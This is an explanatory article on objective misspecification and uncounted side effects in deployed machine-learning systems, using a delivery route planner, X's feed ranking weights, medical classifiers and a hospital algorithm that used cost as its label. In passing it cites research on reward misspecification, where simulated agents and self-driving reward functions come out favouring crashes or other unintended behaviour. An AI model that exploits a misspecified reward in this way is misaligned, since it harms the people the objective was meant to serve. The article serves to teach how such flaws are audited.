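# Objective misspecification and unmodelled externalities: checking whether a deployed system optimises the right target

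## What a deployed system optimises and what its objective leaves out

A deployed machine-learning system is built to raise or lower a measurable quantity, such as minutes of driving, clicks on a feed or errors in a forecast. People often choose that quantity because they can measure it, and it may differ from what the system's owners want. This mismatch is called objective misspecification. Even when the two match, running the system may harm people whose interests the quantity leaves out. Both problems can occur while the software runs normally, its forecasts are good and the metric the team watches improves.

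Suppose a delivery firm uses software to plan routes for its forty vans in one city. The firm's *goal* is to deliver parcels on the promised day, at a cost it can afford, without endangering anyone. Software can't optimise a goal stated this way, so the engineers give the planner an *objective*, a measurable quantity to minimise. Here the objective is the total minutes of van time per day. Van time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

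The planner contains a model that learns from past trips to predict how long each leg of a route will take. The recorded outcome it learns to predict, called its *target variable* or *label*, is the number of minutes between the driver's scan at one door and the scan at the next. The *loss function* is the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Here it averages the squared difference between predicted and recorded minutes over all trips. A *decision rule* then turns the predictions into action by choosing, from all the routes that cover the day's parcels, the one with the smallest predicted total time.

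Suppose the planner starts sending thirty vans a day down a narrow street past a primary school, because the route saves each van four minutes. The added noise and danger are a *side effect*, a consequence of running the system that its objective does not count. They are also an *externality*, a harm or benefit to someone other than the party whose interests the decision serves. The two terms overlap but differ. If the objective ignores extra wear on the firm's own brakes, that wear is a side effect but not an externality, because the firm pays for the brakes. If the city charges vans for blocking a cycle lane and the planner includes that charge in its costs, the harm to cyclists is still an externality, but the objective now counts it at the price the city set. The noise and danger near the school are an *unmodelled externality*, because they appear in neither the objective nor the constraints.

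### Several objectives, one on top of another

Ask what the planner optimises and there is more than one correct answer.

| Level | In the route planner | How it can differ from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average squared error in minutes | A low average can hide large errors on the few legs that matter most |
| Label | Minutes between two scans | Past scans cover only the legs that drivers took; the rule also has to compare legs that nobody tried |
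| Decision rule | Smallest predicted total of minutes | Fewer minutes need not mean more parcels delivered |
| Product metric, by which the firm accepts new versions | Parcels per van-hour in a two-week test | A version can raise it by leaving remote addresses for the next day, and lose a contract a year later |
| Revenue | What retailers pay the firm | Retailers pay; the people who live along the route do not |

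Revenue, in turn, can diverge from the goal. Some of these gaps occur even when nothing is broken. Suppose one leg of a route takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth, when a level crossing closes. The forecast that minimises squared error is the mean, 13 minutes. A detour takes 14 minutes every day, so the decision rule picks the crossing and saves a minute a day on average. If the customer's delivery slot closes after 20 minutes, the firm also misses that slot one day in ten. The forecast is the best possible under its loss, and the rule works as designed, but the loss does not reward the model for estimating the chance of arriving late, and the rule does not use that chance.

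Building a human's priorities into a model's training can serve those priorities less well than applying them afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the alarm should go off whenever 99p exceeds 1 − p, which means at any probability above 1%. Engineers can put the factor of 99 into the decision rule, as that threshold, or into the loss function, where it makes missed cases count 99 times as heavily during training. Weighting the loss lets the human's priorities shape what the model learns, but it worked worse. When the researchers instead trained a model on a plain loss and reweighted its predictions afterwards, its *weighted* loss was lower at every stage of training and in every run. They found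 the same failure on a standard image-classification benchmark.

Their explanation is that a loss function affects both how the model classifies cases and how well it learns to tell them apart. Heavy weights push every prediction towards pneumonia, and refining a middling probability then reduces the loss very little. Two applications don't establish a general law, but they show that one level of the stack can leave out the goal and still serve it, provided another level applies the weights. An auditor who reads only the loss function may therefore blame or clear the wrong part of the system.

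Teams use so many levels of metrics mostly because the outcomes they care about are slow and noisy to measure. *Optimizing things* (2014), a practitioner's blog post, gives the example of a film recommender. A new model has a lower squared error, but user metrics fall when it goes live. The team then turns to A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare, say, daily active users. But daily active users are only a proxy for shareholder value, which nobody can compute as a function of a model's settings. According to the post, a good metric tracks shareholder value, allows many separate trials, gives results quickly and has little noise. Training error easily meets the last three criteria but tracks shareholder value poorly.

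In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide for engineers, Zinkevich gives advice on the same trade-off. The guide defines a metric as any number that a system reports, and the objective as the metric that the algorithm tries to optimise. Zinkevich advises teams to start with a user action that they can observe directly and attribute to the system, such as a click or a download. He tells them to keep next-day visits for tests and launch decisions, and not to use the model to work out whether the user is happy. He is less concerned about the choice of objective early in a project, because nearly all the metrics rise together whichever one the team optimises. A later warning sign is that the team decides not to launch even though the objective has improved. Even launch decisions are a proxy for long-term product goals, according to *Slow Growth and Optimization and Complex models*, a later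 chapter of the guide.

### Two questions and their history

Anyone who runs a deployed system, or lives near one, can ask whether it optimises the right target and what effects this has that the target leaves out.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, similarly suggest that policymakers ask which objective a system has and what perverse behaviour optimising it could encourage. They also point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance because its designer is indifferent to the harm. The delivery firm might see the effect on the school street and be content with it. Checking for uncounted effects is therefore still necessary when the system optimises the intended target. Checking the target also requires someone to decide whose goal is the standard. Zinkevich reports that members of a team often can't agree on the "true" objective,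 and that often there isn't one.

Both questions long predate machine learning. The worry about targets has a well-known source in British monetary policy, which Goodhart (1997) describes in *Whither Now?*. As an economist at the Bank of England, he helped estimate how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971, reasoning that if demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, rates alone could keep it in check. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster than the equation implied. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits as they had not before. The equation for narrow money held up. In other developed countries, he noticed, the equation that failed worst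 was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for purposes of control, "that regularity will collapse". The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's version is narrower, because it concerns a relationship that held while nobody was using it for control. Most training data is collected under the same condition. The link between scans and satisfied customers, for example, comes from a time when no software was influencing the scans.

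Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, stated a related law in the 1970s: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Fieldwork in the United States had found burglars who earned lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, in many cases probably ones they had not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and also made the justice process worse. Campbell's law therefore covers harm to the process as well as the loss of an informative measure, which is all that Goodhart's footnote describes.

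Concern with uncounted costs goes back further still, to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou wrote that industrialists in general attend to the private net product of their operations and not to the social one. The encyclopedia entry *Pigovian tax* gives his example of a factory in a crowded neighbourhood, which deprives the neighbours of light and harms their health. He called such costs "incidental uncharged disservices", a phrase that also fits the vans outside the school.

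The two lines of work met in machine learning when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed "negative side effects" among five practical research problems. Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the robot may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on its task. They also make the link to economics, describing avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

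### Wrong quantity, wrong weight, omission

An objective can go wrong in three ways, and the planner can have all of them at once.

The objective may contain the wrong quantity. A delivery firm cares about when the customer receives the parcel, but the label records when the driver pressed a button. If a driver scans all of a building's parcels at the van door, the stops look quick, and the planner then schedules too little time for that building.

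An objective may contain the right quantities but weight them wrongly. If a delivery planner minimises van minutes + 5 × (late parcels), it will make a parcel late whenever that saves more than 5 minutes. If a late parcel is actually as bad for the firm as 20 extra minutes of van time, the planner chooses wrongly whenever lateness saves between 5 and 20 minutes. Giving something a positive weight also doesn't guarantee that the system will preserve any of it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a toy example in which the objective rises with both meals and customer satisfaction, but its highest feasible point sacrifices satisfaction completely.

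The formula may also leave something out entirely, as it does with children crossing the school street. An omission is algebraically the same as a weight of zero, but the repair is very different. A wrong weight can be fixed by changing a number, whereas fixing an omission requires someone to learn that there is something to count and then find data on it. The firm's records cover vans, parcels and customers, not pedestrians.

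A provider with good intentions can still deploy a system whose objective leaves out some of the people it affects. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, imagine a provider that wants to maximise social benefit as well as its own gain. If it knows what its users need but nothing about anyone else, a solution that is fair to users can still harm non-users, because the specification leaves out their interests.

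*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) offers the nearest published scheme, though its categories are slightly different. It describes nine faulty objectives for simulated systems and sorts them into wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. In a traffic simulation, the true aim was short commutes with little acceleration. Penalising lane changes too little, rewarding speed instead of short commuting time, and measuring speed only near a merge each led to misalignment, but penalising acceleration too little did not. In a simulated epidemic, underweighting the health cost did not cause misalignment, but ignoring the political cost did. The paper classifies this last fault as a wrong concept, though "omission" seems the plainer word. Its more useful result is that a faulty objective sometimes does no damage, so finding a fault in an objective doesn't show that it has harmed anyone.

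A misspecified objective is a different problem from a model that fails to learn a sound one. If forecasts are off for a month after a new bridge opens, the objective may be fine and the model may just need more data. Amodei and colleagues separate the two problems by asking what would happen "in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Perfectly accurate forecasts would end the complaints about the bridge but not those from the parents at the school.

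Some cases are borderline. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes systems that learn an unintended goal even though the specification was correct, which can look from outside just like a bad objective. The pneumonia result is also hard to classify, because the choice of loss changed how well the model learned. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats mismatches from the loss and from the data as one gap between the proxy and the true objective, and proposes to handle both as a generalisation problem. The older distinction between the two is still useful to someone repairing a running system, because more data can fix a data shortage but won't fix the problem with the scans at the van door.

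### Why good accuracy settles neither question

Firms usually defend a model by its accuracy on trips that were not in its training data. For the planner, the measure is the average of (f(x) − y)², where x is what the firm knew about a trip beforehand, f(x) is the forecast and y is the recorded number of minutes. The expression does not include the children in the street or when the customer got the parcel. Two planners could be equally accurate but differ in how well they serve customers or whether they use the school street.

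A perfect score would only mean that the model predicts scans perfectly. Better forecasts can even make matters worse, because a planner that has them will find the four minutes that the school street saves, which a planner with poor forecasts may miss, along with every similar street in the city.

The test data are also limited because they describe the city before the planner was deployed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook, asks readers to write down one probability distribution for the world before deployment and another for the world under the deployed rule, then say which one they estimated and which one they need. The planner's accuracy was measured on data from before deployment, when the school street was quiet because hardly any vans used it.

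## Finding out which objective a system is really following

A system's accuracy doesn't show what it optimises, so an inspector has to work that out from the system's parts, starting with the training data and ending with its actions. An inspector would check the delivery firm's route planner in the following steps.

1. Find the label. Pick twenty rows of the training data and ask the drivers what happened at each stop. This is how the inspector learns that some drivers scan a whole building's parcels at the van door.
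2. Work out what the loss function makes the model forecast. Squared error leads to the mean, which was 13 minutes for the leg with the level crossing. Absolute error would lead to the median, 10 minutes, and make the crossing look even better. Note any extra weight on particular kinds of case.
3. Find the code that turns forecasts into actions. Besides a formula it may contain thresholds, exceptions and hard limits, such as a ban on one street during school hours.
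4. Get the numbers now in use, and their date. Weights often sit in a settings file that staff can change without touching the code, and the value in the code may be only a placeholder.
5. Ask which metric decides whether a new version goes live, and read the records of past decisions. If managers rejected a version that cut van minutes because complaints rose, the firm is also optimising for fewer complaints, even if the planner's formula ignores them.
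6. Compare all this with what the system does. Predict from the documents which of two routes the planner will choose, then run it. If the prediction is wrong, a document is out of date or something is missing.

A company's statement of purpose can suggest what to look for. OpenAI, for instance, says it doesn't build ChatGPT to hold people's attention, a claim to compare with the metrics in step 5.

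### The weights Twitter published in 2023

The social network X, then still named Twitter, published much of the code behind its For You feed on 31 March 2023. Twitter's introduction to the code describes a system that cuts roughly 500 million posts a day to the few that reach one person's screen. Late in that process, a model named the heavy ranker estimates the probability that this user will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

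score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the list of weights from the public repository. A like counts for 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates the ranker, uses the same values for likes, reposts and replies.

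A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175. Another post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28, so it ranks higher, although the user is only a fifth as likely to like it. If the second post also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reported, it loses 0.18 and ranks below the first.

The weights alone don't show what drives the ranking. A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but in the first post it adds only 0.0675 to the score, compared with 0.05 from the like, because replies are much rarer.

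Such a list is also easy to misread. In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis from New York University, a reply is worth 27 reposts, but on the list above it is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. Twitter changed the file soon after publishing it, which probably explains the difference. Social Media Today reported quite different numbers that outside programmers had found in the code: 30 for a like, 20 for a repost and 1 for a reply. These probably belong to the light ranker, a simpler model that narrows down the candidates earlier. According to pashanomics's *Twitter Algorithm Review*, the light ranker's formula weights likes and reposts above replies, unlike the heavy ranker's. If so, a post has to do well on one objective before the system scores it on another.

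Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the formula was the most important thing Twitter had revealed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, he points out that it wasn't in the code. Engineers adjust the weights often and store them separately, so Twitter had to publish them separately. The trained models stayed private, so nobody outside Twitter could compute the probabilities for a real user. He also warns against treating a post's score as a measure of its reach. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach might have grown by less or more, depending on the user and the post.

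### What X has released since

X published a major code update in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tried to trace what decided the ranking in it. Because the repository has about 615,000 lines, they worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished feed, following each input to whatever produces it and setting aside any component that the live feed never calls. Each input led either to code they could read or to something missing from the release.

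They sorted the components into four classes by how much the release discloses. In the first, the formula and its numbers are both public. In the second, the formula is public but X sets the numbers elsewhere. For example, the code gives 0.75 for a factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but the live system can override that value. For the third class, the release shows only a call to an outside service, and for the fourth, only a name.

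The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two least open classes. The audit found 13 dead ends on the live path. All 30 ranking weights in the code had a default of 0.0. X can't have been using those values, because every post would have scored zero. Leftover code from 2023 contained another 36 references to parameters, and anyone who hadn't checked whether the live feed still used that code would have counted them as dead ends too.

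X released its code again in January 2026, in a new repository, and Musk promised to update it every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). One large neural network, Phoenix, now makes the predictions. Helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes X's claim that it has removed every hand-designed input. That left the weights as one of the few places where people still state directly what the feed should favour, and the January release withheld them. By the May update, X had added a version that outsiders could run (X, 2026), but the exact weights were still missing, according to Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again*.

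Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published working weights on 13 August 2026. The August figures in the top half of this table come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. The bottom half shows both lists applied to the two example posts.

| | 2023 list | August 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
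| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Score with 10% like, 0.5% reply | 0.1175 | 0.075 |
| Score with 2% like, 2% reply | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Chance of a report that brings the second post level with the first | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 6,700 |

The penalty for a report has shrunk, but cutting the reply weight shrank the gap between these two posts even more, so a much smaller chance of a report now reverses their order. An inspector who compared the two lists line by line would probably miss this and conclude that reports matter less than they did.

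The August list also gives 8 for a follow, 5 for a quote and −31 for a block. Business Today gives the value of copying a post's link as both 80 times and 40 times that of a like, apparently because it confused a weight with a ratio. The headline of Antipov's article gives 40.

So X now shows its weights, but some of the decision rule is still private. It has withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X says this is to stop people evading them. It also says outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That is good evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't establish that X's servers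 run the same code with the same numbers. In July Musk had promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Step 5, the metric for approving new versions, is harder to trace from outside. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter's engineers defended ranking by saying that users reported more satisfaction, had more conversations and were more likely to come back. None of these is a term in the 2023 formula. Musk cited "user active seconds" when he announced models that predict how long people will spend reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. X hasn't disclosed how much weight these models have relative to the existing signals.

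### Which outcomes does the objective treat as equal?

Few people could say whether −234 is the right weight for a report, but a moderator can have an opinion on whether one expected report should cancel 468 expected likes or about 47 expected replies, as it does on the August list. In 2023, it cancelled 738 likes but only about 27 replies.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) turns such trades into a formal test for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. A formula called the reward function awards the points. The test compares a trip that reaches its destination, one that ends in a crash, and one on which the car never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rank these, from best to worst, as success, parked, crash, so the inspector first checks whether the reward function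 gives the same order.

The next step is to find the crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same. Suppose finishing a 10 km trip earns 10 points, crashing loses 90 and staying parked earns nothing. If p is the probability of finishing, driving earns 10p − 90(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is above 0.9. A car that crashed on one trip in eleven would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked. The break-even point is roughly one crash per 100 km, whereas American drivers cover several hundred thousand kilometres per police-recorded crash. The reward's designer might never have noticed the problem, because every term has the right sign.

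Knox and colleagues applied this and seven other checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Some reward functions gave crashing a higher score than staying parked, because the car collected points for its progress before it hit something. Even the strictest reward function for which they could do the calculation allowed a crash rate far higher than their estimate for drunk teenage drivers. Many papers also left out details needed to calculate the total score, such as how heavily the system discounts later points.

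These were research systems, mostly in simulators, so the results don't show that any car on the road had such an objective. A car trained on one of these rewards might also drive more safely than its reward required. Some of the designers may have kept the crash penalty small on purpose, because a system that is heavily penalised for its early crashes may learn not to move.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards and found that they tended to judge each step separately, although the learning algorithm adds up points over the whole run. The experts also tuned their rewards to the particular algorithm they were using. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues (2025) introduced a score for how closely a reward's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. In a trial with eleven practitioners,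 those who could see the score more often chose a reward that led to good behaviour. The trial was small, but the check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to write down the "true" reward first.

### Where to put the cost of a wrong decision

For a classifier, the trade-off to examine is between kinds of error. In the pneumonia example, a missed case counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the alarm threshold at 1%. The experiments by Autor and colleagues are a reason to check the decision rule before objecting that the 99 is missing from the loss function, where an inspector might expect to find it.

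They trained one kind of neural network on chest X-rays and another on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. In each experiment, they made one class matter 99 times as much as any other. For the X-rays, this class was pneumonia or one of three other conditions, and for the pictures it was cats or maple trees. They ran weighted training and later adjustment five times each, and scaled the weights so that an untrained guess would have the same expected loss either way.

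Adjusting afterwards gave the lower average weighted loss in every case. For pneumonia, the loss fell from 0.805 to 0.749, or 7%. It fell by 27% for cats and 15% for maple trees, but only 1.4% for infiltration, a shadow on the lung, where the two methods' runs overlapped. The effect on the final classifications was smaller: clear for pneumonia but absent, on average, for two of the other three cases. Leaving the weights out was worse than putting them in the loss, so the inspector should still object if the 99 appears nowhere.

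The weight weakened learning by pushing forecasts towards pneumonia, and a formula shows how far. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the forecast that minimises the weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A model trained with the weighted loss gives a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia a forecast of 92%, and a patient with a 50% chance a forecast of 99%. Suppose the model can't yet tell these two patients apart and treats both as 30% cases. Learning to separate them improves the plain loss substantially. It improves the weighted loss, with the weights scaled to the same sum, by only about a thirteenth as much. Training adjusts a model in proportion to such improvements, so weighted training does little to teach the model a distinction that doctors would want. At very low probabilities the effect reverses, and learning to separate patients improves the weighted loss more than the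 plain one. Autor and colleagues therefore accept that weighting could help where the early learning is easy.

An older line of research argues for training a forecasting model to lower the cost of the decisions made from its forecasts. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, considered problems such as scheduling power stations a day ahead, where a shortage of electricity costs far more than a surplus. They ran each forecast through the scheduling step, calculated the cost of the resulting schedule, and adjusted the model to lower it. The schedules were cheaper than those from a model trained for accuracy, even though the forecasts were less accurate.

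Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a forecast's loss as how much worse the resulting decision is than the best decision given the true values. Suppose a van can take route A, which really takes 20 minutes, or route B, which takes 22. A model that forecasts 19 minutes for A and 18 for B picks B and wastes 2 minutes. A model that forecasts 30 and 40 picks A and wastes none, although its errors are much larger. The first model therefore scores better on squared error, even though it picks the slower route. The decision-based loss is hard to train on directly because it stays flat until a forecast changes the choice and then jumps, so Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a smoother substitute. In their experiments, the substitute helped most when the model was too simple for the data, for instance a straight line fitted to a curve.

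That condition largely reconciles the two sides. A model that is too simple will be wrong somewhere, and training on decision loss moves its errors to places where they don't change the choice. A model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities needs this less, and an ordinary prediction loss makes fuller use of the data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize Versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization*, proved a version of this for large samples: forecasting first and then deciding performs better if the family of models contains the truth, while training on the decision performs better if the family is far enough from it.

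The pneumonia result doesn't refute Donti and colleagues, because multiplying the errors on one class by 99 is much cruder than passing each forecast through the actual decision. For a yes-or-no alarm from a large network, training with the plain loss and setting the threshold afterwards looks like the better default. It also lets a hospital change that factor from 99 to 50 without retraining the model. There is a stronger case for training on decision cost when a simple model feeds a complicated schedule.

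### Working backwards from behaviour

An inspector who lacks the documents, or doesn't trust them, can use the same formulas in reverse. Suppose a supplier won't say how it trained its pneumonia model. The inspector looks at the patients for whom the model forecast about a 92% chance of pneumonia, and finds that 10% of them had it. The forecast implies odds of 11 to 1, but the real odds were 1 to 9. Dividing the first by the second gives 99, the weight in the loss, provided the model learned to minimise that loss. Autor and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which compares the objective implied by a model's forecasts with the one its builders intended.

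We can infer the weights behind the decision rule in a similar way. If the alarm goes off once the true probability reaches 5%, the hospital is acting as if a missed case were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of what is in its policy document.

Outsiders studying a feed can usually see only the posts that people were shown. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study in which 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded both their For You feed and the feed of accounts they follow. Comparing the two feeds shows which posts the ranking promoted but not which weight was responsible, a limitation that Bekavac and Mayer criticise in outside audits generally. Ziv Epstein, one of the study's authors, thought the heavy weight on replies was a likely cause. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product,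 also blamed the angry posts in people's feeds mainly on the reply predictor. He added that X had since given that predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends. If so, the study describes an earlier version of the feed, and a table with one weight for replies may not fully describe the current one.

Behaviour also shows how much weight a system gives something only when that weight could change the system's choice. If the fastest route in the delivery firm's records is always the quietest too, the records fit both a planner that values quiet streets and one that ignores them. To distinguish the two, the inspector would have to give the planner a made-up map on which the fastest route runs past a school, and see which route it chooses.

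## Predicting the wrong quantity: the choice of label

The inspector of the route planner started with its label because everything later in the system depends on the label. A hospital can set its alarm threshold using the right factor of 99 and still raise the wrong alarms if its model learned to predict something other than pneumonia.

### How a team settles on a label

Teams often reach a label through a series of small substitutions, each of which looks reasonable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, recorded one such series as it happened. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to buy a car on finance, and sells these details to dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers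 would keep buying them.

CarCorp staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined quality as the chance that a particular dealer would finance the person. Predicting this required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and these were ranges, such as 476 to 525. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, so the data scientists ended up trying to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

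Too many people fell in the credit score range that straddled 500, and the model did little better than chance. Free tax data didn't help, the team decided against buying better data, and two months later the company halted the project. A business analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and no longer explained it in terms of what makes a good lead.

Each substitution also changed who stood to gain. With dealers' decisions as the label, nearly every applicant has some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model copies the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With the 500 rule, a person scoring 480 may never reach a dealer, even one who used to finance such people. The same rule might also introduce dealers to applicants they would have ignored. Passi and Barocas don't say which label is fairer. The team never discussed that question,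 and chose largely on the basis of what data was available and what it cost. The researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company, but we can't tell from one company how common they are.

Social scientists would call lead quality a *construct*, something people reason about but can't observe directly, and the credit range a *measurement* of it. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this distinction to algorithms and to fairness itself, which they treat as a construct that statistical fairness scores measure imperfectly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) summarises their argument and uses Y\* for the construct and Y for the recorded proxy. For example, job performance is a Y\*, and the supervisor's review an employer has on file is a Y.

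Random gaps between the label and the quantity it stands for do limited damage. If drivers scan parcels a little early or late at random, the errors roughly cancel out. Systematic gaps don't, and the error they cause is called *label choice bias*. Arrest records are a common example, because they depend on where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

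The best-known case of label choice bias comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outsiders rarely see, as well as the patients' later medical records.

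The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The programme was for people with complex health needs, so the researchers tested whether equal scores meant equal health. Let R be the score and H the number of chronic conditions active in the following year. E[H | R, group] is the average of H among patients in one group who have score R. An unbiased score should satisfy

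E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

at every value of R. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also differed. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

The researchers then replaced H with cost, C, and the gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm used total medical spending as its label and predicted it about equally well for both groups.

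An invented example shows how correct cost forecasts can lead a programme to treat equally ill patients differently. Suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per condition in one group and $1,600 in another, whose members find it harder to get to a doctor. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, a patient with four conditions gets in from the first group but not from the second, where four conditions cost $6,400 and it takes five to qualify. Greater accuracy can't help, because every forecast is already right.

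In the real data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but used emergency departments and dialysis more. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including barriers such as transport, work and child care, and patients' dealings with doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

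The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeating the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used each patient's actual number of conditions, which no model knows in advance, so the 46.5% measures the size of the disparity, not what a retrained model would achieve.

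### What other labels would have done

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, again without race, and changed only what each was trained to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients who were not in the training data.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
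|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2%, down from 18.7%).

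The programme was partly meant to save money, but even a hospital that cared only about its budget would probably have done better to predict avoidable costs than overall cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Cost was still a respectable choice of label. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

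Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and they corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the algorithm's inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The paper ends with a plan to build such a change into a later version of the product, but it does not show that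 hospitals received it. These figures describe one product as it was about a decade ago, not the tools that hospitals use in 2026.

### Tal's three questions

A team can look for this kind of error before it trains anything. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, suggests that designers ask three questions about their labels:

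1. What do the labels in the data actually reflect?
2. What are they intended to reflect?
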